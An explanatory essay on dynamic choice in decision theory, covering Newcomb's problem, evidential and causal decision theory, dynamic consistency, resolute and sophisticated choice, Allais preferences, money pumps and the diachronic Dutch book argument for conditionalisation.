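# Coherence over time in rational choice, and its test in Newcomb-like problems

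## Newcomb's problem, plans and consistency over time

Dynamic choice is the part of decision theory that deals with successive choices whose result depends on the whole series. A standard example is saving. Andreou's *Dynamic Choice* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) describes someone who plans to save for a decent retirement but who, each time the moment comes, prefers to spend the money on one more small treat and start saving afterwards. She may come to expect this of herself, and so join a programme at work that moves part of her pay into a retirement fund, penalises withdrawals and requires a month's notice to leave. If the programme also charges $100 a year, she is paying that money to stop herself from doing what she will later want to do.

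Joining is sensible, given what she knows about herself. But a person with the same income who planned to save and then did so would have the same pension and an extra $100 a year. Many philosophers and economists hold, as a general principle, that a rational agent does not work against its earlier or later self, and so would avoid the saver's predicament. Such an agent does not plan one thing while foreseeing that it will do another, and it does not pay to prevent a choice that it would make later.

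The saver goes wrong because her preferences change as payday approaches, so when she spends she no longer wants what she wanted when she planned. A harder test of the principle is a case where the agent wants the same thing throughout and someone has predicted what the agent will choose. In such Newcomb-like problems, the outcome depends partly on a reliable prediction of the choice, or on something else that is correlated with the choice but not caused by it.

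### The two boxes

Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, brought the original problem into philosophy and named it after William Newcomb, the physicist who devised it. An agent faces two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a predictor forecast the agent's choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing and otherwise left it empty. The agent knows all of this.

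| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

As far as the agent knows, Nozick's predictor has never been wrong about one of the agent's choices. A fallible predictor is more convenient for calculation, and in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* Wells uses one who is 90% reliable, meaning that whichever act the agent chooses, there is a 0.9 probability that the predictor foresaw it.

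Two natural ways of reasoning about the choice conflict. The first favors two-boxing. The million is already in the opaque box or already missing, and nothing the agent does now will change that. In either case, both boxes together contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, so two-boxing dominates one-boxing, meaning that it does better in every state of the world. The second favors one-boxing because of the predictor's record. People who take only the opaque box nearly always find a million in it, people who take both nearly always find it empty, and the agent has no reason to think herself an exception.

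Evidential decision theory (EDT) makes the second thought precise. It ranks acts by how good the news would be that one had performed them. Write K for a state of the world, here one of the two possible predictions, and u for utility. The evidential value of an act A is

V(A) = Σ P(K given A) × u(A and K),

where the sum runs over all the states K. With utility equal to dollars and a 90% reliable predictor:

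- V(one-boxing) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000
- V(two-boxing) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

With these payoffs, the two choices have equal expected value when the predictor is 50.05% reliable. An evidentialist therefore takes one box whenever the predictor is more reliable than that, which is only slightly better than a coin toss.

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they can be expected to bring about. Its formula, in the version due to the philosopher David Lewis, differs in one term:

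U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A and K).

The probability of K no longer depends on the act. Let p be the agent's probability that the predictor foresaw one-boxing. Then U(one-boxing) is 1,000,000p, and U(two-boxing) is 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p), or 1,000,000p + 1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so a causalist can choose it without knowing how the predictor works or even having a view about what the prediction was.

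A K must be a state that the agent's present act does not affect. Weirich, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass, and also wasted if he is going to fail, so he should not study. Passing cannot be one of the fixed states, because studying affects it. Lewis's states are what he called dependency hypotheses, which fully specify how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on the present act. For the student, one such K would be that he passes if he studies and fails otherwise. With states defined this way, the causal formula gives full weight to an act's effects and ignores only what the act indicates without causing. The prediction in Newcomb's problem can be a fixed state because it was made before the agent chooses.

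The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who set out the contrast between the two theories in 1978, took V to measure an act's news value and U to measure its efficacy in getting what the agent wants. The two rarely diverge in ordinary life, but they can diverge without an uncannily accurate predictor. Weirich mentions medical cases in which one underlying condition produces both an illness and a tempting habit, so the habit is evidence of the illness but doesn't cause it. A Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins has the same structure, because each player's cooperation is strong evidence that the twin cooperates too but has no influence on what the twin does.

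Evidentialists defend one-boxing with an argument known as "Why ain'cha rich?". Suppose one agent faces Newcomb's problem every month and takes one box, while another faces it every month and takes both. The one-boxer will average about $900,000 a month and the two-boxer about $101,000. Evidentialists ask why two-boxers end up so much poorer if their choice is rational. Wells develops a reply that goes back to Gibbard and Harper. In this reply, an observer fills the opaque box only for people with blue eyes, who happen to favour taking one box. They get rich, even though they forgo $1,000 every month, but nobody would credit their wealth to good decisions, because they had opportunities that the others lacked. A causalist holds that the predictor likewise determines people's opportunities before they choose, and that two-boxers do as well as anyone could with the boxes in front of them.

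The comparison is instructive but will not persuade a committed evidentialist. As Wells notes, evidentialists also take both boxes in the blue-eyes case, because an agent who knows the colour of her own eyes learns nothing about it from her choice. They can answer that the example leaves out the one feature of Newcomb's problem that made them take only one box. Philosophers remain divided. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 31% of respondents accepted or leaned towards one-boxing, and roughly 40% favoured two-boxing.

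The standard Newcomb's problem contains a single choice, so the agent cannot disagree with an earlier or later self. She can if another choice comes before or after it. For example, a causalist who hears about the boxes before the predictor makes the forecast has a reason to bind herself to taking only one. Defining this kind of disagreement precisely requires some technical concepts.

### Trees, plans and dynamic consistency

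Decision theorists draw a series of choices as a tree. Huttegger and Rothfus (2021), in *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice*, use three kinds of node: choice nodes, where the agent makes a move; natural nodes, where the world makes a move and the agent learns something; and terminal nodes, which are outcomes.

A woman with a job offer can accept today or ask for a week to decide, during which she will find out whether a rival firm will make her an offer. If it does, she will choose between the two firms; otherwise, she will choose between the first firm and staying where she is. The decision tree has a choice node at the root, a natural node after "ask for a week", and another choice node for each thing she might learn.

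A plan specifies one move for every choice node that the agent could reach by following it. This tree has five plans. One is to accept today. The other four begin with asking for a week, and combine either of two responses to a rival offer with either of two responses to silence. "Accept today" is a complete plan even though it doesn't say how she would respond to a rival offer, because an agent who follows it never faces that choice. In game theory, a strategy must specify a move at every choice node, including those that the agent's own earlier moves rule out, so she has eight strategies.

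The continuation of a plan at a node is the part that remains to be carried out from there. Suppose she plans to wait, then take the rival's offer if one comes and otherwise accept the first job. The continuation of this plan after the rival's offer is to take that offer. The plan to accept today has no continuation at that node, since it never leads there.

Huttegger and Rothfus call an agent dynamically consistent in a tree if, whenever a plan is acceptable to the agent at node a and following it could lead to a later node b, the continuation of that plan is acceptable to the agent at b. An agent is dynamically consistent without qualification if this is true in all trees.

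The condition runs in one direction only, so a plan that was unacceptable at the start need not stay unacceptable. Huttegger and Rothfus leave this open deliberately to allow for incomplete preferences, where an agent neither prefers one of two options nor finds them equally good. In an example from Andreou, Kay has no preference between a beach holiday with her children and a two-month course in oil painting. She prefers a seven-day holiday to a six-day one, but the extra day does not make her prefer the holiday to the course, as it would if she had found the two equally good. Suppose that Kay can take the seven-day holiday now, or wait and choose later between the course and a six-day holiday. At the outset, waiting and then taking the six-day holiday is a bad plan, because she could have seven days instead. Once she has waited, the seven-day holiday is no longer available, and the six-day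 holiday is an acceptable choice against the course. The one-way condition permits this change of verdict, which a two-way condition would count as irrational.

This leniency lets Kay wait, then take the six days, and so end up with something plainly worse than she could have had, without making a single choice that looks wrong when she makes it. Andreou reports a more serious case from the philosopher John Broome, in which Abraham sets out to sacrifice Isaac and turns back at the foot of the mountain. Obeying God and saving his son are incommensurable for him, so either choice is defensible at either moment. But setting out and turning back is worse than never having left, because setting out has already damaged the trust between father and son. Huttegger and Rothfus accept that rational agents can end up with such results. In their view, it matters more that rationality permits an agent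 to avoid them than that it guarantees the agent will.

In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz (2021) calls a plan choosable if it would be a rational choice for an agent who could settle on a whole plan at once, with all possible plans as options. A plan is implementable if the agent could rationally make each of its moves when the time for that move arrives. Dynamic consistency, for Schwarz, means that a plan is choosable if and only if it is implementable. The requirement that choosable plans be implementable is close to Huttegger and Rothfus's condition. The converse requires that moves which are rational one at a time add up to a choosable plan, and Kay and Abraham violate it.

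One reason to think that rationality requires even the weaker condition is that an inconsistent agent can foresee that she will reverse her own judgement. She may then pay a fee to commit herself to the plan she now prefers, which leaves her worse off than if her attitudes had stayed the same. Huttegger and Rothfus also consider an objection: an agent might favour a plan, turn against it halfway, and return to it in time to complete it. She has done what she set out to do, so she seems to have made no mistake. They answer that she was still open to criticism by her own standards in the middle. If the tree had started at the middle node, she would have failed to carry out the plan she judged best there. This answer works only if her initial attitudes have no special authority over her later ones. That assumption is reasonable, but it also raises the question of why either set of attitudes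 should constrain the other. Philosophers who believe that what is rational at a time depends only on the agent's state at that time reject the demand for consistency over time altogether.

### Myopic, sophisticated and resolute choosers

The definition tests an agent's judgements about plans. What the agent then does depends on how she deals with her own future choices. Steele and Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, illustrate this with the story of Ulysses, which makes a very small decision tree. Ulysses must sail past the island of the sirens. He can have the crew tie him to the mast, in which case he will reach Ithaca after some humiliation and has nothing further to decide. Or he can sail unrestrained and then choose, while hearing the sirens' song, between sailing home and staying on the island for good.

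Before he sets out, Ulysses's first choice is to sail unrestrained and go home. His second is to go home tied to the mast, and his last is to stay on the island. He also knows that hearing the Sirens' song will make him prefer to stay. Ulysses is thus dynamically inconsistent, because he will refuse to carry out the rest of the plan he ranked highest at the start.

| Chooser | Forecast of the later choice | First move | Result |
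| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Myopic | None | Sails unrestrained | Stays on the island |
| Sophisticated | He will want to stay | Has himself tied to the mast | Home, with humiliation |
| Resolute | He will keep to the plan | Sails unrestrained | Home, without humiliation |

A myopic chooser, whom some authors call naive, treats every path through the decision tree as open to him and starts on the one he now prefers. A sophisticated chooser works backwards. He asks what he will want at the last choice node, rules out the paths he would not follow, and picks the best of those that remain. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out because he adopted it, even where he would choose differently if he decided afresh and no external constraint forces him to follow the plan.

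Myopic Ulysses plans one thing and does another. Sophisticated Ulysses avoids this by accepting humiliation to block a choice he would otherwise make, much as the saver accepts the loss of $100. Foresight limits the damage from his inconsistency but does not remove it. Only the resolute chooser gets the outcome the planner wanted without an added sacrifice, and the dispute is over whether a rational agent can choose this way.

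Steele and Stefánsson are skeptical of resoluteness. If Ulysses, all things considered, prefers to stay when he hears the song, they find it hard to see what it could mean for him to choose against that preference for the sake of a plan. He may care about keeping his commitments, but then breaking one is part of what is bad about staying, so it belongs in the description of that outcome and his preferences will reflect it. They suspect that defenders of resoluteness may be imagining later "choice points" at which the agent is not really free to choose. They add that Ulysses is a poor example of resoluteness, since the song changes his attitudes, and that its defenders mostly have other cases in mind.

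Those defenders include the philosophers Edward McClennen and David Gauthier, who argue that rationality consists in following the way of deliberating that best serves one's concerns, rather than always choosing the act that best serves them. A way of deliberating that sometimes holds an agent to her plans may do better than one that reconsiders them at every node. As Andreou reports, Michael Bratman once held that rationality can require keeping to a plan against one's current preferences, but has since moved towards the view that the agent is under rational pressure to change those preferences instead. Bratman's later position partly accommodates Steele and Stefánsson's view, because it implies that an agent who keeps to her plan need not be choosing against what she prefers at the time.

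### When earlier and later selves should agree

Nobody should expect planning and execution to match in every tree. Schwarz names conditions under which one might expect it.

The agent's basic desires must stay the same, meaning that if she initially prefers one complete way the world might go to another, she must still prefer it at every later choice point. Schwarz restricts this condition to uncentred desires, which concern what the world is like rather than the agent's location in it. For example, wanting the ship to reach Ithaca is uncentred, but wanting the pain to be over by now is centred. Ulysses and the saver both fail the condition.

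Her beliefs must change by conditionalisation. When she learns that E is true, her new probabilities must be her old probabilities given E. If she gave 0.5 to rain, and 0.2 to rain with strong wind, then on learning that it is raining she must give 0.4 to strong wind. When she plans what to do in case of rain, she weighs her options by her probabilities given rain, and those are the probabilities she will have once she learns that it is raining. Someone who updates in another way will later weigh the same options by different probabilities. The philosopher Brian Skyrms showed that even a sophisticated chooser who plans to update in some other way will, in specially built decision trees, make choices that add up to a sure loss.

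The agent must also know that she updates in this way, and be confident that she will choose rationally at every choice point. A guest who expects to be drunk by midnight is sensible to hand over her car keys at eight, and no theory of rational choice should count that against her.

Schwarz does not accept that, under these conditions, any remaining conflict between an agent's plans and her acts must be the fault of her decision theory. At any moment an agent controls only her present act, and on his view she should treat her later acts much as she would treat another person's. Two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma can each do the best in their power and still do badly as a pair, and a causalist does not infer that either was irrational. If a person's successive selves stand in the same relation, their agreement may be a matter of luck even when her desires are stable and her beliefs well managed.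 A defender of the principle has to explain why successive selves do not stand in that relation, given that they, unlike the two players, want the same things.

The saver's case cannot decide between these views, because her desires change. Cases in which an agent forgets what she knew cannot do so either, because forgetting is not conditionalisation. In most Newcomb-like problems, the agent wants money throughout, learns as she should and trusts her later judgement. If she still pays to stop herself, neither changed desires nor mismanaged beliefs can excuse her.

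## Delayed rewards and the Allais choices

Economists first met the problem in a case where desires do change. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagines a consumer who has a fixed stock of wealth to spend over a period and draws up the plan that looks best to him today. Strotz concludes that the consumer generally won't keep to the plan if he is free to reconsider it, even when his means and wants turn out as he expected.

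The trouble comes from discounting, which means giving a pleasure less weight because it lies in the future. A man may look forward to champagne on 26 September because that is his birthday, which stays equally important all year. If he instead cares about the day according to how far off it is, the weight he gives it changes as the day approaches.

Suppose an agent values a sum of money at its amount divided by one plus the delay in days. On day 10 he will be able to take $50 at once or wait until day 15 for $100.

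| Judged on | $50 on day 10 | $100 on day 15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day 0 | 4.55 | 6.25 |
| Day 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Day 10 | 50 | 16.7 |

On day 0 he wants to wait for the $100. By day 6 he is indifferent, and after that he prefers the $50. The formula is only an illustration, but people do behave this way. Gul and Pesendorfer cite experiments by Kirby and Herrnstein (1995) in which people preferred the smaller reward when they could have it immediately and the larger one when both were delayed.

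Now suppose that on day 0 someone offers to replace the whole arrangement with $60 on day 12, which is worth about 4.6 to him. A myopic agent declines because he thinks he will get the $100, and on day 10 he takes the $50. A sophisticated agent knows that he would take the $50, so he accepts the $60. He does better if he can instead pay $1 today for a lock that delivers the $100 on day 15 and blocks any earlier payment, which is worth 5.25 to him after the $1. Strotz calls the sophisticated agent's strategy "consistent planning" and the purchase of a lock "precommitment".

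By day 10, the agent who bought the lock regrets it and would pay up to $33 to be released. If a trader sold him the lock for $1 and then a key for $30, he would end up with $19. He would have had $50 if he had bought neither, so the lock is worth buying only if no key will be available.

Strotz thought that precommitment was common. He pointed to Christmas savings clubs with poor returns, and to his own salary, which he chose to receive over twelve months instead of nine although he could have used the interest. He was puzzled that people don't bind themselves more often. He attributed this to uncertainty, since someone who doesn't know what he will want later has a reason to keep his options open.

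Strotz proved that discounting by distance avoids the conflict only if the agent discounts at a constant rate, so that each further day of delay cuts a reward's value by the same proportion. If each day of delay leaves 90% of the value, the $100 is worth 2 × 0.9⁵, or about 1.18, times as much as the $50 on every day from day 0 to day 10. Strotz supposed that most people are born overvaluing what is near, and that parents and social pressure teach them to plan as if they discounted at a constant rate.

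He did not conclude that the others are irrational. In his view, a man has no reason to obey yesterday's plan just because it was best yesterday, though he must take the coming conflict into account. This makes the discounter a weak test of coherence over time. The discounter applies the same formula every day, but it measures delay from the current day, so his ranking of two dated payments changes. He therefore fails Schwarz's condition that an agent's basic desires about the world stay the same.

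### The Allais choices in two stages

Shefrin (2025) groups procrastination with another habit: people plan which risks they would accept tomorrow, then change their minds as events unfold. An agent can do this even if her tastes never change. The standard example comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who described two choices:

- $1 million for certain, or a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing;
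- an 11% chance of $1 million, or a 10% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise in either case.

The most common pattern in experiments is to take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. Expected utility theory forbids this combination. The theory assigns a utility u to each outcome and ranks lotteries by their average utility, weighted by probability. Someone who prefers the certain million must then have

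u($1M) > 0.10 u($5M) + 0.89 u($1M) + 0.01 u($0).

Taking 0.89 u($1M) from both sides and adding 0.89 u($0) gives

0.11 u($1M) + 0.89 u($0) > 0.10 u($5M) + 0.90 u($0),

which means that she should prefer the 11% chance of $1 million. The axiom she has violated is independence. It requires that if she prefers one lottery to another, she still prefers it after someone mixes both, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery.

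Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* describes how the decision theorist Howard Raiffa turned Allais's choices into a two-stage decision. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If the agent draws an orange ball, she receives a prize Q and has nothing to decide. If she draws a white ball, she chooses between $1 million for certain (the "sure million") and a 10/11 chance of $5 million (the "gamble"). She announces at 8:55 what she will choose if the ball is white, draws at 9:00, and, if it is white, chooses at 9:05.

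When Q is $0, planning to take the sure million gives her an 11% chance of $1 million, and planning to gamble gives her a 10% chance of $5 million. When Q is $1 million, the same two plans give her the options in Allais's first choice.

Suppose she has the common preferences and would also take the sure million over the gamble in a straight choice between them. If Q is $0, she announces at 8:55 that she will gamble, but at 9:05, after drawing a white ball, she takes the sure million. If she instead preferred the gamble in a straight choice, she would abandon her plan when Q is $1 million, announcing that she will take the sure million and then gambling. The economist Mark Machina made the general point that whichever of the two she prefers in a straight choice, one value of Q makes her abandon her plan.

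Her ranking of lotteries is the same at 8:55 as at 9:05. At both times she prefers $1 million for certain to a 10/11 chance of $5 million, and a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Drawing the white ball only changes which of these choices she faces.

A trader can make money from this. Suppose Q is nothing and she begins with a ticket that pays $1 million on a white ball. Before the draw, the trader offers to exchange it for a ticket to the gamble, for a fee of $100, and she accepts. If the ball is white, he offers to exchange it back for another $100, and she accepts again. She ends up with $1 million less $200 if the ball is white, and with a loss of $100 if it is not. In both cases she would have been better off refusing to trade.

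### From consistency to expected utility

Raiffa asked two questions about the urn. If the ball is white, should the choice at 9:05 depend on what Q was? And should the announcement at 8:55 differ from the choice at 9:05? Someone who answers no to both must make the same announcement whatever Q is, and so cannot have Allais's preferences.

The argument has three premises. The first, reduction, is that the agent judges a plan only by the probabilities it gives to final outcomes, however many steps lead to them. The second, dynamic consistency, is that the plans she accepts at the start match what she accepts later. The third is that at any point in the tree she chooses as she would if the tree began there. McClennen calls this premise separability, and Machina calls it consequentialism.

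She prefers the certain million in Allais's first choice, so by reduction she plans to take the sure million when Q is $1 million. By dynamic consistency, she does take it at 9:05. By separability, she would also take it at 9:05 if Q were nothing. Dynamic consistency then requires her to plan to take it in that case too, and by reduction she must prefer the 11% chance of $1 million to the 10% chance of $5 million.

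This argument requires plans and later choices to agree in both directions. Under the one-way condition that Huttegger and Rothfus use, an agent who finds both options acceptable at 9:05 could have Allais's preferences without violating any premise. This is ruled out if adding a dollar to either option would make her prefer it, but it remains possible if she finds the two options hard to compare, as Kay did with her holiday and her painting course.

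The economist Peter Hammond gave the most general version of the argument, first in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988) and again, in different terms, in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022). He considers every finite decision tree, and treats an agent who reaches a later node as facing a new tree that starts there. He asks when one set of preferences between pairs of lotteries can explain her choices in all these trees as avoiding results she could predictably regret. Her choices must lead to the best lottery available in the whole tree, and also in each tree that starts at a later node. These two requirements conflict in Raiffa's urn for someone with Allais's preferences.

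Hammond proves that such an explanation exists if and only if the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, satisfy independence, and satisfy a similar principle for events without given probabilities. With continuity and some further conditions, this yields expected utility. Plans hardly matter in this version, because only the agent's actual move at each node counts. The result depends mainly on the assumption that every later node can be treated as the start of a new tree, which is again separability.

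The proof gives less support to completeness. Hammond's definitions count an agent as indifferent between two options if neither is regrettable when she has only those two. Kay therefore counts as indifferent between the course and both the six-day and the seven-day holiday, although she prefers seven days to six, so her preferences are not transitive. Someone who thinks that rational people can find options incomparable will reject this definition of indifference, which the theorem relies on.

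### Risks already borne and plans already made

Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989) defends agents with Allais's preferences by rejecting separability. At 9:05 the 89% chance of drawing an orange ball is gone, but Machina holds that it is still relevant because the agent has borne it. She should still evaluate her options as parts of the lottery she faced at 8:55. When Q is nothing, she is then comparing a 10% chance of $5 million with an 11% chance of $1 million, as she was before the draw, so she gambles as planned and doesn't pay the trader a second fee to change her ticket back.

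McClennen's resolute chooser also gambles, because that was her plan. Lotito regards the two models as substantially equivalent, and Machina counted resolute choice among the forerunners of his approach. But Machina explains the choice by including the risk she has already borne in what she prefers at 9:05, while McClennen lets her carry out a plan that she would not choose afresh.

The table shows what each kind of agent does if she has Allais's preferences, would take the sure million in a straight choice, and gets nothing for an orange ball.

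| Chooser | Plan at 8:55 | Choice at 9:05 | Premise given up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Myopic | Gamble | Sure million | Dynamic consistency |
| Sophisticated | Sure million | Sure million | Reduction |
| Machina's | Gamble | Gamble | Separability |
| Resolute | Gamble | Gamble | Separability |

The sophisticated chooser gives up reduction because she would take the 10% chance of $5 million in a single act but does not pursue the same odds when they depend on her own later choice. This can lose her money. Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, describes an agent who prefers the gamble to the sure million in a straight choice, and whose prize for the other 89 balls is $1 million. She would like to plan on the sure million but knows that she would gamble. Before the draw, she can accept a contract that pays $900,000 where she would otherwise have had to choose and $1 million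 in the other cases. She accepts it, although she could have had $1 million whatever happened by refusing the contract and later choosing the sure million.

Machina's agent avoids such costs, but her choice at 9:05 depends on something that did not happen. Consider two people with her tastes, each holding a white ball and facing the same two options. If the ball had been orange, one would have received nothing and the other $1 million. The first gambles and the second takes the sure million. A defender of expected utility will ask whether this difference matters to them. If it does, perhaps because winning nothing is more bitter for someone who had been certain of a million, then the bitterness belongs in the description of the outcome. The two people then face different options, and their choices don't violate independence. If they don't care about the difference, it is hard to see why they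 should act on it. Machina can answer that riskiness is a feature of the whole lottery, so no description of a single outcome will capture it. That answer makes sense at 8:55, but at 9:05 it requires the agent to keep counting a risk that can no longer affect her.

Leonard Savage, whose axioms for expected utility are the best known, reported having Allais's preferences himself and then deciding they were a mistake. Hammond quotes his comparison with a man buying a car for $2,134.56. The man is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems small. Then he realises that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car. In the same way, a 10% chance and an 11% chance look nearly alike until one imagines already holding the white ball.

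Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, argues against resolute choice by asking how it would work. Like Steele and Stefánsson, he does not accept that a rational agent would gamble while preferring, all things considered, to take the million. She might instead change her preferences when she adopts the plan, but if she has to do that to avoid exploitation, her original preferences look defective. Adopting the plan might also make her unable to deviate from it. Gustafsson finds it implausible that people can do this, and adds that such an ability would give her an extra option at the start, and a trader could attach a cost to it. Finally, she might care about sticking to her plans, but Gustafsson asks why she should once her reasons for making the plan no longer apply.

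McClennen can answer that the resolute agent gets the lottery she wanted at 8:55 and pays nobody for it. Gustafsson replies that this reason is good at 8:55 but poor by 9:05, when the alternative to following the plan is the sure million, which she prefers, rather than the position she would have been in without a plan. This reply is strong in Raiffa's urn case because nobody rewards her for being resolute, as a predictor might.

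Hill (2020) argues that the standard treatments in this debate misstate dynamic consistency, and that a better formulation removes its conflict with departures from expected utility.

### Money pumps and foresight

The trader in the Allais case is running a money pump, a series of offers that leaves an agent paying for something she could have kept for free. Gustafsson gives an example from 1955 about academic jobs. You have an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. You prefer it to an associate professorship at $5,500, and you prefer that to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because each time the prestige outweighs the small difference in pay. But you prefer the assistant professorship to the full one, because it pays so much more. The dean charges you $20 to move from full professor to assistant, $20 to move from assistant to associate, and $20 to move from associate back to full.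 You end up with the job you started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

If you know the whole sequence in advance, you can stop this pump by reasoning backwards. You would pay for the last exchange, so accepting the second would leave you with the full professorship and less money. You prefer the assistant professorship to that, so you accept the first exchange, refuse the second, and keep a job you prefer to the one you had. The trader in the Allais case likewise fails against a sophisticated agent, who sees that she would change her ticket back and so does not pay to change it.

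Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, devised a money pump that foresight cannot stop, in which the exploiter repeats any offer you refuse. Its weakness is that the backward reasoning assumes you would still trust your own rationality after making an irrational move. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this assumption with a pump in which every move that foresight recommends ends the dealings.

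In this version the dean asks for his money first. For $20 you can keep the full professorship and hear no more offers. If you refuse, he will offer you the associate professorship in exchange. If you refuse that too, he will offer the assistant professorship. At the last step you would give up the full professorship for the assistant one. Knowing this, you would treat the middle step as a choice between associate and assistant, and you would take associate. So at the first step you are choosing between the full professorship less $20 and the associate professorship. You pay the $20, although you could have kept the job for nothing by refusing all three offers.

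Gustafsson constructs a similar pump that works on the agent at the urn. Suppose that Q is nothing and she already has a ticket to the gamble. The trader tells her that if she draws a white ball, he will offer to exchange the gamble for the sure million at no charge. Before the draw, he says he will cancel that offer if she pays him $100. She knows that she would accept the exchange, which would leave her with an 11% chance of $1 million. She prefers a 10% chance of $5 million, even at a cost of $100, so she pays him, although she could have kept the gamble for free by refusing the exchange.

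Gustafsson criticises her combination of preferences, not the payment, which is sensible given those preferences and her forecast. His argument does not require that anyone ever meet such a trader. It relies on the principle that if a combination of preferences would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, then that combination is irrational in every situation. Someone who accepts this principle can use the pump to test whether her preferences are coherent. A person who will never meet the trader may reject the principle, and will then see the pump as a reason to avoid certain traders.

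The money-pump test does not work equally well for every axiom. Gustafsson concedes that for continuity he has only something close to a money pump. Continuity rules out, for example, refusing even the tiniest risk of sudden death in exchange for a second candy bar. A trader can collect a fixed sum from an agent who violates continuity, in return for an arbitrarily small chance of having to give something up, but he cannot reduce that chance to zero.

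Foresight therefore does not protect someone with cyclic preferences or Allais's preferences from every pump. A resolute agent can escape by planning to refuse every offer and then doing so, and Machina's agent can escape the urn pump because she would not exchange the gamble for the sure million. Both escape by rejecting separability, which Gustafsson's pumps assume. His pumps also hold the agent's preferences fixed, as do betting-loss arguments about how someone revises her beliefs. But the preferences of Strotz's discounter change between the day a trader sells him a lock and the day the trader sells him a key. The trader profits from the difference between the two days' rankings, so his profit does not show that either ranking is incoherent.

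## Beliefs that change or get lost between choices

A trader can also profit from the way someone revises her beliefs, even if her desires stay the same. Schwarz's conditions require her to revise them by conditionalisation. The best-known argument for this rule is a Dutch book over time, a series of bets that together guarantee her a loss, although each is acceptable to her when she makes it. David Lewis devised the argument, and the philosopher Paul Teller published it in 1973.

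### A sure loss from the weather

Suppose again that someone gives 0.5 to rain tomorrow and 0.2 to rain with strong wind. If she sees rain, conditionalisation requires her to give strong wind 0.4, but her own rule is to give it only 0.2. A trader who knows this sells her three tickets tonight, each at the price she considers fair:

- for $20, a ticket that pays $100 if there is rain with strong wind;
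- for $20, a ticket that pays $40 if the day is dry;
- for $10, a ticket that pays $20 if it rains.

If it rains, he comes back before anyone knows how strong the wind will be and offers her $20 for a fourth ticket that requires her to pay him $100 if the wind is strong. By then $20 is her fair price for it, so she sells.

| | Dry | Rain, light wind | Rain, strong wind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
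| Cost of the three tickets | −$50 | −$50 | −$50 |
| Their payouts | $40 | $20 | $120 |
| Price of the fourth ticket | none | $20 | $20 |
| Payout she owes on it | none | $0 | −$100 |
| Total | −$10 | −$10 | −$10 |

The first two tickets together amount to a $40 bet on strong wind, with a refund if the day is dry. She buys this bet for $40 and, if it rains, sells it for $20. Those trades alone would cost her $20 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't, and the third ticket makes her loss the same either way. In general, if her rule differs from her conditional probability by δ, the trader can take δ × P(E) from her for every dollar at stake. If her rule gave strong wind too much probability instead of too little, he would make the opposite trades.

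Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, presents the bets in this form and adds that an agent who conditionalises is safe from a sure loss. A trader could reproduce any pattern of gains and losses from betting with her at two different times by betting with her only today. And no set of simultaneous bets can guarantee him a profit if her beliefs obey the probability axioms.

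Briggs (2009) points out in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* that the argument assumes that the things the agent might learn exclude one another and cover every possibility, and that she cannot be mistaken about which of them she has learned. The argument shows that if she has a rule for revising her beliefs, any rule except conditionalisation exposes her to a sure loss, but it does not prove that she needs such a rule at all.

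### Seeing the loss coming

The philosophers Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher objected that the agent will foresee the Dutch book. She knows her own rule, so she can work out tonight that the three tickets lead to a loss and decline them.

Skyrms replies that even if she declines tonight, the trader can still offer $20 for the fourth ticket if it rains, and she will still sell it. Tonight she thinks that this ticket, given rain, is worth $40. She therefore expects to lose $20 if it rains, or $10 overall, which is the amount she would lose for certain by buying the three tickets. If the trader adds a cent to every deal in her favour, she prefers to buy, because buying leads to more deals. Foresight leads her into the loss, much as it led the professor to pay the dean in the money pump. The trader also has a good reason to return, because if he starts with the same beliefs as she does and conditionalises,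 he will value the ticket at $40 and gladly pay $20 for it.

If the agent declines tonight, she at least avoids a guaranteed loss, because she comes out $20 ahead if it rains and the wind is light. She buys the tickets because she judges that the gamble she would otherwise face is no better. This is enough for Skyrms, who wants to show that her rule looks bad to her before she uses it. If she could choose a rule tonight, she would choose conditionalisation.

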